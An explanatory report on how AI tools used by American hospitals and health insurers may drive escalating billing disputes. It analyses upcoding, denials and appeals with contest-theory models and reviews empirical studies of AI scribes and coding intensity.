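# Escalation when opposing parties each deploy optimizing AI agents

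## Who are the opposing parties, and what do their AI systems do?

When two parties in a dispute each use an AI system to press their side, one side's gain is often the other's loss, and both can end up spending more without either coming out ahead. Billing in American health care is the best-documented case. Hospitals and doctors use AI to document care and bill for it. Health insurers use AI to check those bills and to reduce or refuse some of them.

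A principal is the person or organisation an AI system acts for. An optimizing agent is an AI system that chooses its actions to raise a measured result for its principal, such as revenue collected or payments avoided. A provider is a hospital, clinic or doctor that delivers care and claims payment for it. An insurer, known in the industry as a "payer", is the health plan that reviews and pays the claim.

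Most working-age Americans have private insurance, usually through an employer. Medicare is the federal programme for people over 65. Traditional Medicare pays providers directly, while in Medicare Advantage the government pays private insurers to cover the same people.

The two sides, insurers and providers, are not always separate companies. State insurance regulators surveyed 93 health insurers in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the 76 that sold policies to individuals, 14 owned provider groups and 12 belonged to one, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025).

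### From the bedside to the payment

Take two patients. One sees a family doctor about a sore knee. The other goes into hospital to have part of the bowel removed.

Depending on the insurer, the operation may need prior authorization, which is approval the provider must obtain from the insurer before giving care. Four large American insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3 percent of those codes, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), which the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) wrote after a workshop with executives from hospitals, insurers and technology firms. So the hospital's staff look up the rule, fill in the form and attach records that show why the patient needs the surgery.

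After treating a patient, the doctor writes a note recording what the patient had, what the doctor considered and what was done about it. A coder or software then translates the note into standard codes, one set for diagnoses and another for procedures. The codes go onto a claim, which is the bill to the insurer. The insurer can pay the claim, deny it, ask for the medical records, or pay for a cheaper code than the one billed, which is called downcoding. A provider who disagrees can appeal with more documentation, and in a difficult case two doctors may end up arguing over the claim by phone.

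Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93 percent of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Patients and providers appeal about 12 percent of Medicare Advantage denials, and by PHTI's figures 82 percent of those appeals succeed. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so that rate can't be applied to all denials. Still, it suggests that many winnable appeals never get written, which matters once software can write them cheaply.

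### Why a fuller note pays more

The insurer pays for an office visit according to the level of its evaluation and management code. A returning patient's visit can be level 1 to level 5, and the insurer pays more for each higher level. The level depends on either how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took.

Suppose the doctor examines the sore knee, prescribes an anti-inflammatory drug and writes down only that. The note supports roughly a level 3. If the doctor also reviewed the patient's diabetes and blood pressure, decided to leave both treatments alone and wrote that down too, the visit can support a level 4. A doctor who did all of this but wrote only the first note has given up money the clinic had earned. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) notes that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions and understate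 how hard a decision was.

Hospital stays work differently. Medicare and many private insurers pay one price for the whole stay, and the price depends on the diagnosis-related group, or DRG, into which the patient's codes fall. Many of these groups come in tiers: no complication, a complication, a major complication. Each tier has a weight, and the basic formula is

payment = hospital's base rate × weight of the tier.

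Suppose the base rate is $10,000, and bowel surgery has a weight of 1.5 without a complication and 2.0 with one. (These are round numbers, not real prices.) Two days after the operation, a blood test shows that the patient's haemoglobin has dropped. If nobody records this as a diagnosis, the hospital collects $15,000. If the surgeon adds the line "anemia due to blood loss" to the record, the stay moves up a tier and the hospital collects $20,000. The operation and the length of the stay may be the same either way.

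The higher tier exists because patients with complications cost more to treat on average. The extra $5,000 serves that purpose if the anemia called for a transfusion and closer monitoring, but it is harder to defend if the anemia was one slightly low value that nobody acted on. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers and so a party to the dispute, examined this diagnosis in its analysis of hospital claims. The association argued that such secondary diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find.

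Coding intensity is how severe or complex the billed codes make a given set of patients look. It can rise because records become more complete or because someone inflates them. Upcoding means billing a higher level or more diagnoses than the patient's condition and care justify. Upcoding and more complete records are hard to tell apart from billing data alone. LaPointe reported in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) that insurers blame AI billing tools for rising costs, while the vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation.

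Risk adjustment means paying a health plan more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, as the government does in Medicare Advantage. In that program, the extra money from a fuller record goes to the insurer, and the doctor gains only if the insurer has agreed by contract to share it.

### The tools on each side

The provider's best-known tool is the ambient scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals first bought scribes to spare doctors from typing notes in the evening. Dai and colleagues accept that the tools have reduced burnout, but they also describe a shift in how vendors market them. In 2025 the vendor Ambience Healthcare advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance", where the revenue cycle is every step from the visit to payment. Another company, Doximity, gives its scribe away. Once transcription is free,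 vendors have to compete on what they do with the transcript, including support for higher billing codes.

Later in the process, other provider tools read the chart and propose codes, or prompt the doctor to add a diagnosis. Others fill in prior authorization forms and draft the explanation of why the patient needs the treatment. AI tools can also pick out the denials most likely to be overturned and draft the appeal letters, as Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues describe in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026).

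Insurers use software to sort requests by difficulty, extract the relevant facts from medical records and compare them with the coverage rules. Once the claim arrives, other models look for duplicates, unusual billing patterns and, according to Humphreys, upcoding. A few insurers also lower visit levels automatically, as Cigna began to do in October 2025 for many level 4 and level 5 claims.

| Tool | Side | What it does | What the buyer wants to change | What a person still does |
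|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Provider | Drafts the note from the conversation | Less time on notes; more complete billing | The doctor edits and signs |
| Code suggestion | Provider | Proposes diagnoses and billing codes | More revenue per visit or stay | A doctor or coder accepts or rejects |
| Request and appeal drafting | Provider | Fills in forms, writes justifications and appeals | Fewer denials; more money recovered | Staff check and send |
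| Request triage | Insurer | Sorts requests and matches them to coverage rules | Lower cost per decision | A clinician handles likely denials; software may approve alone |
| Claim review | Insurer | Flags duplicate, unusual or inflated claims | Fewer improper payments | An examiner looks at flagged claims |
| Automatic downcoding | Insurer | Replaces a high visit level with a lower one | Lower payment per visit | Possibly nothing, until the provider objects |

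The fourth column is based mostly on how companies market and describe these products. That is weaker than direct evidence of what the models were trained to do, which outsiders rarely get.

Under risk adjustment, insurers want complete lists of diagnoses rather than lower codes. In the regulators' survey, 29 of the 93 insurers already used AI for risk adjustment. The same company can therefore welcome a scribe's long problem list in its Medicare Advantage business and fight it in a plan it sells to employers.

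### Assistants, for the most part

Many of these tools are not agents in the sense defined above. A scribe drafts a note and stops, and a triage tool sorts a queue. Neither takes a series of actions to increase revenue or savings, and a person usually approves the result.

The fullest figures on this come from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the staff report on a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Asked what share of their algorithms run with no human intervention, 54 of 84 insurers answered zero, 21 answered 5 percent, and two answered 75 percent. The zeros are slightly weaker evidence of human oversight than they appear, because 14 of those 54 companies put all of their AI under "other", and several written explanations for that category amount to "we don't use AI for decisions".

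AI's role also differs between approvals and denials. Slides presenting the health plans' position in the National Conference of State Legislatures' *AI & Health Insurance* say that algorithms can approve up to 80 percent of requests, but that plans do not use them to deny care on clinical grounds. Some states now require a person to make those denials. Since June 2026, Washington State has allowed only licensed clinicians to deny a request as medically unnecessary, and AI cannot be the sole basis for the decision, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. It is less clear how much the person really decides. Mello and colleagues warn that a reviewer may start with a preconceived notion of the right answer if an AI tool has picked the evidence and written the summary.

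Escalation can happen without an autonomous agent, because the organisation using the tool can do the optimizing. Imagine a hospital that tries out two AI scribes for six months. Neither product takes revenue into account, but one happens to list every chronic condition that comes up in conversation, while the other leaves most of them out. The finance department compares the billing and renews the first scribe's contract. Meanwhile, an insurer's analysts notice more level 4 visits and lower the threshold at which their software requests records. After a few rounds of such changes, each approved by a person, the tools on both sides are roughly where an optimizer would have moved them.

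Falling costs also encourage escalation. A hospital that pays staff to write each appeal will let small denials go, but with a drafting tool it can contest nearly all of them. An insurer with cheap automated review can examine claims it used to approve without checking.

It is unclear how strong this selection is in practice. Revenue is clearly not the only reason to buy a scribe. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) studied hospitals that use medical-records software from Epic, the largest American supplier, and found that adoption was about 70 percent at nonprofit hospitals and 29 percent at for-profit ones, after adjustment for size, workload and other differences. Adoption was also higher where staff had more patients to handle. If hospitals bought scribes purely to bill more, one would expect for-profit chains to have the higher rate. The loop also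 runs through contract renewals and committee meetings, so it is slow, which gives people time to notice it and stop.

### How widely each side uses AI

Estimates of AI adoption by hospitals vary. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that compared the surveys, cites a federal figure of 71 percent of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024. It also cites an analysis of another year of the same survey programme, which found only 18.7 percent using any AI in five operational workflows. The surveys cover different technologies and have different respondents.

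The firmest baseline for hospitals' use of generative AI, the kind that writes notes and letters, is the survey of 2,174 hospitals in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). In 2024, 31.5 percent of the hospitals used generative AI, and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year. Hospitals seem to have carried out those plans, judging by the headline result of a later study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

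Scribes have spread fastest. By June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic's software, or 62.6 percent, belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient scribe or was installing one. That count overstates use, since a pilot at one clinic can put every hospital in the system on the list. It also leaves out most American hospitals, which use other software. PHTI cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted AI for clinical documentation.

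Billing departments are further behind. In a survey of health systems reported by HIT Consultant (2026), 37 percent used generative AI somewhere in the revenue cycle, including 48 percent of large systems, and 45 percent used some form of AI in "denial-related workflows". Yet only 14 percent of 250 finance and billing staff reported using AI on denials in a 2025 survey by the data company Experian Health, summarised in HFMA's *AI adoption in healthcare finance lags despite claims process promise* (2025). Growth over a few months can't explain a gap that size. "Denial-related workflows" is a loose phrase that probably covers much that the Experian respondents would not have counted. AI use in health systems is clearly rising, though. In 2026, 75 percent of 120 health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59 percent a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system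 AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

Nearly all the evidence on insurers comes from the commissioners' survey. Sixteen states sent it in October 2024 to insurers with more than $250 million in premiums or a large share of a local market. Of the 93 that answered, 78 used AI, which is the 84 percent that most accounts repeat. But the survey defined AI broadly enough to include generalized linear models, statistical methods that insurers were using long before anyone called them AI.

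Fewer insurers used AI for work that affects a claim. Of the 93 insurers, 18 (19 percent) had AI in live use for prior authorization, 31 (33 percent) for deciding claims and 42 (45 percent) for managing patients' use of care more broadly. Mello and colleagues give higher shares from the same survey (37, 44 and 56 percent), but those match the survey's table only if insurers that planned to start within a year count as users.

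Of the 76 insurers in the individual market, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, including 29 that had it in production. For denials, 9 were interested and 4 had it in production. The figure of 29 seems inconsistent with the 18 in the survey's overall table, so both are best treated as approximate. The answers are also nearly two years old, and another 16 insurers expected to have AI running in prior authorization by the end of 2025.

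Estimates suggest that providers spend far more on AI than insurers, but the estimates are shaky. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put health care's AI spending in 2025 at $1.4 billion, with about $1 billion from health systems and only $50 million from insurers, as Roy and S K reported for Reuters in March 2026. The same article reports that UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026. Menlo's estimate may well leave out the AI that insurers build for themselves.

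### Escalation, waste and collusion

AI on both sides could lead to several different results, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In an escalation, each side raises its effort in response to the other. Evidence of it would be insurers tightening their review because coding had risen, and hospitals then changing their documentation or appeals because of the tighter review. Two sides adopting tools in the same year isn't enough, since both may be buying them because they have become cheap.

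In the bowel surgery example, if the anemia changed nothing about the care, the extra $5,000 is a transfer, meaning that money moves from one party to another without using up any resources. The insurer, and eventually whoever pays the premiums, loses exactly what the hospital gains. Waste, or deadweight loss, means resources used up, or worthwhile care forgone, with no matching gain to anyone. It can include the software the hospital licensed to find the diagnosis, the insurer's software for challenging it, and the hours both staffs spend on the appeal. It also includes the treatment a patient gives up on while waiting for an answer. Game theorists call this a contest, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and the effort is lost whoever wins. Not all spending on these tools is lost, since a scribe that frees a doctor's evening is valuable even if it never changes a bill.

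Tacit collusion, in which parties coordinate without any agreement and benefit at others' expense, would look different. For instance, a hospital's and an insurer's systems might settle into a pattern in which the insurer's system doesn't challenge high billing codes and employers cover the cost in premiums. Denials and appeals would fall, and the two sides would appear to outsiders to have stopped fighting.

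## Why might two opposing optimizers escalate?

Suppose a hospital and an insurer disagree over $1,000 of a bill. The hospital can improve its chances by searching the chart harder and writing a better appeal, and the insurer can improve its own by reviewing the claim more closely. The standard model of how much each will spend comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's "Efficient Rent Seeking" (1980). Tullock's players were bidding for a political favour, but economists have since applied the same mathematics to many other contests. Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, includes lawsuits among its examples.

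### A fight over $1,000

Call the disputed sum V. The hospital makes x units of effort and the insurer makes y, where a unit might be a page of argument or a chart searched, and each unit costs c. The hospital wins with probability x/(x + y), so if it makes twice the insurer's effort it wins two times out of three. Both sides pay for their effort whoever wins. The hospital's expected profit from the fight is therefore

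V × x/(x + y) − c × x.

One more unit of effort raises the hospital's expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)². The hospital keeps adding units until that gain has fallen to c, the cost of a unit. Solving Vy/(x + y)² = c for x gives the hospital's best response to whatever the insurer does:

x = √(Vy/c) − y.

The insurer's best response has the same form, with x and y swapped. In equilibrium, neither side wants to change its effort given what the other is doing. The two sides are alike here, so they make the same effort, and putting y = x into the formula gives x = V/(4c). Each unit costs c, so each side spends V/4, whatever the value of c.

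The table shows an example with V = $1,000, where a unit of effort costs $25 without AI and $2.50 with it. "Net" means expected winnings minus spending, and the insurer wins by keeping the money.

| Who has AI | Hospital's effort | Insurer's effort | Each side spends | Hospital wins | Hospital's net | Insurer's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | $250 | 50% | $250 | $250 |
| Hospital only | 33 | 3.3 | $83 | 91% | $826 | $8 |
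| Both | 100 | 100 | $250 | 50% | $250 | $250 |

When both sides have AI, a tenfold gain in productivity can simply produce ten times the paperwork. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the same argument about lawyers in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They distinguish outputs, such as briefs and motions, from outcomes, such as winning a case. If the outcome depends on being better than the other side, making outputs cheaper mostly leads both sides to produce more of them.

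Each side has a reason to buy the tool, even though the bottom row looks like the top one. If the licence costs $20 a claim, buying it raises the hospital's net from $250 to $806 when the insurer has no AI, and from $8 to $230 when the insurer has it. The hospital therefore buys in either case. The insurer does too, and both end up with $230 instead of the $250 they would have had if neither had bought. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

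In the middle row, where only one side has AI, total waste falls from $500 to $165. A study of that period alone would find that AI had cut the cost of disputes by two thirds, but the saving disappears once the other side also has AI.

The table leaves out the steps between the rows. If both sides start at 10 units with cheap tools and the hospital moves first, its best response is 53. The insurer's best response to 53 is 93, the hospital then goes to 99.9, and after that they barely move. This is escalation in the strict sense, but it stops after a few rounds, so "arms race" can mislead.

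AI will surely lower the price of a page of legal work, which falls by 90 percent in the example, but for a contested claim that price is a poor guide to the total bill. Some legal scholars expect AI to make disputes cheaper. Abramowicz (2026), in *Law's Cost Disease*, writes that justice "might soon get much less expensive". According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, legal services will become cheaper as long as productivity grows faster in law than in other sectors. This is right for work that has no opponent, and Curl and colleagues accept that their argument does not apply to estate planning.

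The exact cancellation of c depends on the model's assumption that the hundredth page costs the same as the first. This isn't true of people, because staff get tired and overtime costs more, but AI may bring it closer to true. If the cost of effort x rises as x to the power γ, the two sides together spend 1/(2γ) of the prize, according to a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026). With γ = 2, each side spends $125 on our claim. Software has nearly constant costs, so replacing people with it moves γ toward 1 and raises spending toward $250 each. In this version of the model, AI increases the total spent on each dispute, even though it makes every page cheaper.

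### How much effort counts, and which claims are worth a fight

Twice the effort doesn't necessarily give a side two-to-one odds. Tullock allowed for this by raising each side's effort to a power r, so that the hospital wins with probability x^r/(x^r + y^r). The higher r is, the more a difference in effort affects the odds. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that each side spends rV/4 for any r up to 2. If r is 0.5, each side spends $125 on the $1,000 claim. If r is 2, each spends $500, and their combined spending equals the full value of the claim.

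At r = 3, the formula has each side spending $750, or $1,500 in total for a $1,000 prize. Baye and colleagues proved that this cannot be an equilibrium, because a side that expects to lose money can spend nothing. Instead, the two sides vary their spending unpredictably, and on average their combined spending never exceeds the prize. Laboratory results fit this fairly well. When Millner and Pratt had people compete for an $8 prize, the players spent the equivalent of 56 percent of the prize at r = 1, where theory predicts 50 percent. At r = 3 they spent 84 percent, far below the 150 percent that the naive formula gives.

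In a billing dispute, r depends largely on how the rules are written. If a hospital may bill for anemia only when the patient had a transfusion, a good appeal letter adds nothing. If the rule asks whether the anemia was "clinically significant", the letter may decide the outcome. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, model lawsuits in which success depends on both the true degree of fault and each side's effort. The justice of the result and the amount the two sides spend depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault. AI could make effort more or less decisive. Fluent appeals might sway a tired reviewer, but software that finds the one relevant laboratory value in a 400-page chart makes the facts count for more.

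A dispute also has a fixed cost, F, because each side has to retrieve and read the record before writing anything. In the basic model, each side nets V/4 before paying F, so both will fight only if V is more than 4F.

Suppose the gap between a level 3 and a level 4 office visit is $40 (again, not a real price). If F is $50, neither side would contest it. If AI cuts F to $5, any sum above $20 becomes worth fighting over. Each side pays $5 to open the file and $10 to argue, so the tenfold cut in F raises total spending on this claim from nothing to $30. When V is between F and 4F, one side acts and the other lets it go. An insurer that lowers visit levels automatically, while clinics still write appeals by hand, is probably in that range.

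More disputes can be a good thing. Bebchuk and Chang show in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* that plaintiffs may bring frivolous suits when litigation is cheap relative to the stakes, and may give up on some valid ones when it is expensive. Providers and patients file few Medicare Advantage appeals, but they already win most of them. Some of the small claims that AI brings into dispute will be ones the insurer should have paid.

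### Why a fuller note stops being evidence

So far the dispute has been over a sum that both sides can see. Insurers also have to decide how much to pay for a patient's illness in the first place, and they know about the illness mainly from records the provider writes.

Economists have studied this problem for insurance generally. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers a contract whose payments depend on an outcome that one party can falsify at a cost. For a broad class of such costs, the best contract that gives that party no reason to falsify keeps the payment flat for low outcomes, then raises it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of the outcome.

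Suppose, as a simplification, that faking an extra dollar of severity costs a provider 60 cents in trouble and risk. The insurer can then pay up to 60 cents more for each extra dollar of reported severity without making faking profitable. If software cuts the cost of faking to 6 cents, the insurer can add only 6 cents. It then has to choose between payments that barely rise with severity, which underpay providers who treat the sickest patients, and payments that rise in line with severity, which make inflating it profitable. Hospital tiers are a problem because payment jumps from one tier to the next. In the bowel surgery example, one line in the record was worth $5,000, so a hospital could profit even if adding that line cost it $4,000.

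This can be wasteful even if the provider is honest. Kaplow (1994), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts When Establishing the Amount of Losses Is Costly*, studies claimants who know their true loss but must pay to demonstrate it. If the insurer pays more to those who demonstrate high losses, claimants spend too much proving them. So even if the vendors are right that their tools only correct old under-documentation, society could still be paying too much for the correction.

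A provider can also make claims harder to check. *Hardball and the soft touch* analyses policyholders who spend money to raise the insurer's cost of verifying a loss, because an insurer that finds checking expensive may settle generously. A 12-page note where 2 pages would do also raises that cost, whether or not anyone intended it to. If the insurer can't commit in advance to an audit strategy, some claimants misreport the size of their losses even in equilibrium, according to *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*.

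It is tempting to conclude that any cheap documentation is worthless as evidence. Frankel and Kartik's result suggests something narrower. They model people who take costly actions to show how high their "type" is, which here would be how sick the patient is. Two numbers matter. One, β, measures how steeply the reward rises with apparent severity. The other, σ, measures how quickly documentation gets easier as true severity rises. It normally does get easier, because a doctor with a complicated patient has more to write down and finds it faster. The share of the reward that goes up in smoke is

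β/(β + σ).

When β and σ both equal 1, that share is half. It doesn't depend on the absolute cost of documentation. If a tool makes every note ten times cheaper for everyone, notes get longer until the same share is used up, and the sickest patients still have the longest notes.

A tool lowers σ and increases waste when it helps most where there is least to report. If σ falls from 1 to 0.25, the wasted share rises from 50 to 80 percent. If σ reaches zero, a convincing record for a healthy patient is no harder to produce than one for a sick patient, so the note can't be used to tell them apart. A scribe that only transcribes the visit probably leaves σ about the same, since complicated patients have longer conversations, but software that proposes a diagnosis from one slightly low blood value lowers σ. "AI documentation" is therefore too broad a category for this question, and the two kinds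 of tool should be studied separately.

### What happens to a measure that someone optimizes

According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen with billing codes, for example, even when no entry is false.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients recovering from bowel surgery, 20 have serious anemia and another 30 have a slightly low hemoglobin value that nobody acts on. Surgeons working from memory record the diagnosis code for anemia in 18 of the serious cases and 3 of the trivial ones, so 86 percent of the coded patients are seriously anemic. The hospital then installs software that prompts the surgeon at every low value, and all 50 patients get the code. This adds the two serious cases the surgeons had missed and 27 trivial ones. Every entry is true, but only 40 percent of the coded patients now have serious anemia.

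Suppose the insurer notices that patients with the code now cost less to treat, and cuts the extra payment to match. Hospitals without the software then lose money on their serious cases, because the new payment is based on coded patients who are mostly barely ill. Their best response is to buy the software too. Hospitals can therefore push one another to escalate even if the insurer never challenges a claim.

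If an insurer judges its review system on payments avoided, the system will look just as successful when it denies proper claims from clinics that never appeal as when it denies improper claims. Proper claims from those clinics are also easier to find than improper ones.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, describes an adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which people deliberately adapt to beat the measure. Spam filters are the classic case. A standard classifier is designed for data that don't react to it, but spammers do react, so accuracy drops soon after the filter goes live. Li infers that such games have no fixed equilibrium. This can be consistent with the contest model, where effort settles at 100 units, because total spending may level off while the tactics it buys keep changing. A company's security budget, for example, can stay flat for years while new attacks keep appearing.

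### When the fight doesn't grow

Under the best-response formula, a player should do less once the other side's effort gets large enough, a point that talk of arms races usually leaves out. An insurer that still pays $25 a unit should stop contesting altogether once the hospital makes 40 units. In equilibrium, the insurer still makes 3.3 units and expects to net $8, so a fixed cost of $10 would be enough to drive it out. The weaker side could just as easily be a two-doctor clinic facing a national insurer. Low spending on disputes is weak evidence that a system works well, because hardly anyone spends anything when the clinic accepts the lower payment, yet the result may still be unjust.

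Something similar happens over several rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies evenly matched rivals fighting a series of battles for one prize. A lucky early win makes the race lopsided and limits total effort. The paper proves that effort never uses up the full value of the prize, however long the series runs. Appeals are structured a bit like this, with a denial followed by one or more levels of review. A hospital that loses badly at the first level may not pursue the next.

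A cap on effort can save money without changing either side's chance of winning. If the rules allow each side only 20 units at $2.50, each uses all 20, spends $50 instead of $250, and still wins half the time. But the cap is hard to keep in place. American courts are supposed to keep discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, in proportion to the case. Curl and colleagues point out that if documents become cheaper, judges may allow more of them. Length is also easier to cap than quality, so each side can shift its effort from writing more pages to polishing the permitted ones.

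Both sides also spend less when the facts clearly favor one of them. Corchón covers contests in which one side starts with the better case. If the hospital would win a fraction q of such disputes when both sides make equal effort, each side spends q(1 − q)V, where V is the amount in dispute. On a $1,000 claim, each side spends $250 if the dispute is even and $90 if the hospital has a 90 percent case. In the second case the hospital still wins exactly 90 percent of the time, because the two efforts cancel, so the combined $180 doesn't change the odds. It would be better if the insurer corrected its mistake when the hospital pointed it out, and AI might help with that. The Volokh Conspiracy post predicts that AI will make courts and settlements better at telling cases apart. If that carries over to billing, fewer disputes will start out near 50-50.

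Hospitals and insurers also meet again and again, which ought to favour a truce. Suppose they face a $1,000 dispute every month and agree to split the money without argument, for $500 each. If one of them breaks the deal, a token effort wins the whole $1,000 that month, but afterwards they fight every month and net only $250. Let δ be what a dollar from next month's dispute is worth today. Keeping the truce pays if

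500/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000 + 250δ/(1 − δ),

which works out at δ ≥ 2/3. Any hospital and insurer that expect to do business for years should clear that easily.

One likely reason they fight anyway is that neither can tell whether the other is keeping the bargain, since inflated codes and sicker patients look alike in the billing data. The stronger side may also prefer to fight. By Corchón's algebra, a side does better in the contest than with an even split if its rival's costs are more than about 2.4 times its own. In the table, a hospital with a tenfold advantage expects $826, so it has no reason to accept an even split of $500.

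The two sides could still agree on an uneven split. If they shared equally what they saved by not fighting, the hospital would get $909 and the insurer $91, the same ratio as their odds in the contest. This fits a principle of litigation economics, cited by Curl and colleagues, that the side with higher costs settles on worse terms, other things equal. Each side therefore has a reason to buy AI to improve its bargaining position, even if it expects to settle every claim. The waste is then mostly the money spent on licences. A truce at the expense of premium payers would start to resemble the tacit collusion that economists study in models of repeated pricing.

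### What each version predicts

These mechanisms would leave different traces in claims data.

| If this is what's happening | Expect a rise in | Expect little change or a fall in |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have cheaper effort | Appeals, pages and record requests per disputed claim | Spending per disputed dollar; each side's win rate |
| Only one side has it | That side's win rate | Total spending on disputes |
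| Effort decides more | Spending per disputed dollar; payment gaps between similar patients | The effect of the medical facts on who wins |
| Opening a dispute costs less | Number of disputes | The typical sum in dispute |
| Documentation no longer tracks severity | Coded severity | Signs that are harder to fake, such as transfusions and deaths |
| Hospitals optimize a particular code | Share of patients with that code | Average cost of treating those patients |
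| The sides have reached a truce | Claims paid without a challenge | Denials and appeals |

The top row is easy to miss because the share of appeals that succeed could stay the same for years while the number of appeals multiplied. Evidence that one side is reacting to the other is even harder to find. One test would compare hospitals that deal with the same insurer. If the insurer is responding to coding, it should tighten most on the hospitals whose codes have risen, and those hospitals should then change their notes or appeals more than the others.

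## Does AI on the provider side raise coding intensity?

AI tools on the provider side probably raise coding intensity, but the best-measured effect is small and comes from AI scribes in clinics. Insurers' largest cost figures concern hospital stays, and the main study behind them did not record which hospitals used AI. It is even less clear how many of the extra codes are accurate.

### Coding was rising before generative AI

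Hospitals were billing for more severe illness years before they had language models to help, when human coders still searched the charts. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from that period. The inspector general of the federal health department found a sustained shift toward higher-severity hospital billing in Medicare from 2014 to 2019, and warned that many of these cases were vulnerable to improper payment. A study of 2012 to 2016 found more stays with major complications and higher payments, but no matching increase in how ill the patients were.

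The share of returning patients' office visits billed at level 4 also rose, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* by the health-data company Trilliant Health. Trilliant also cites a multistate estimate that upcoding of hospital stays added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019.

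Level 4 visits were already gaining about 1.3 points a year, and a before-and-after comparison can easily make this trend look like an effect of AI. A clinic that installs a scribe and sees a 1.3-point rise the next year can't tell from that rise whether the scribe had any effect.

### Scribes and office visits

Medicare pays doctors by the relative value unit, or RVU. Each service is worth a set number of RVUs, and the fee is that number times a dollar rate, which was about $32 in 2025. A doctor's total RVUs can rise because the doctor sees more patients or because the average visit is billed under a higher code.

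*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF offered its physicians a choice of AI scribes and let them decide when to start. Of the 1,565 physicians in the sample, 698 adopted one.

Holmgren and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among users with the change among non-users over the same weeks. Suppose users go from 3.00 to 3.10 units a visit while non-users go from 3.00 to 3.06. Users rose by 0.10, but 0.06 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 0.04. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the scribe. They checked the weeks before adoption and found no sign that users' units per visit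 were already rising faster than non-users'.

The actual estimate was also 0.04 extra units per visit, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. Each week, users billed 1.81 more units (0.86 to 2.75) and saw 0.80 more patients (0.05 to 1.56). The share of claims with a denial did not change. At Medicare's rates, the extra weekly units are worth $3,044 per physician per year.

The effect on coding is small. If moving up one level adds about one unit, 0.04 units a visit means that one visit in 25 moved up a level. Physicians in the sample averaged roughly 7 to 10 visits a week (many academic doctors see patients part-time), so coding accounts for only 0.3 or 0.4 units of the 1.81-unit weekly gain. The rest presumably comes from seeing more patients.

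The estimate could still be too high or too low. It could be too high because physicians might start using a scribe just as they decide to build up their practices, which would make the scribe look more productive than it is. It could be too low because the comparison adjusts for how ill each patient looked from the previous year's diagnoses. A scribe that lengthens the list of diagnoses raises that measure too, so the adjustment may hide part of the effect. The authors, most of whom work for the institution that bought the scribes, say further research is needed to establish whether the extra units reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

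The flat denial rate is only mildly reassuring, because an insurer that doubts a visit was level 4 may pay for a level 3 visit rather than deny the claim. The data also end six months before Cigna began lowering visit levels automatically.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found a much larger effect. The study covered 1,868 physicians at a six-hospital academic network that rolled out Abridge's AI scribe between May 2024 and November 2025. Physicians got access at different times and did not know the date in advance, so the study could compare those who had access with those still waiting. This reduces the problem of physicians choosing when to start.

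Access to the scribe raised output by about 35 work RVUs per physician per month. Work RVUs are the part of the total that covers the doctor's own labor, and they often determine bonuses. The paper describes the increase as 21 percent of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15 percent of 226.8. Physicians held five or six more appointments a month, and level 4 and level 5 visits rose by about three. Physicians accepted 80 to 90 percent of the AI's text unchanged, so their review was usually light.

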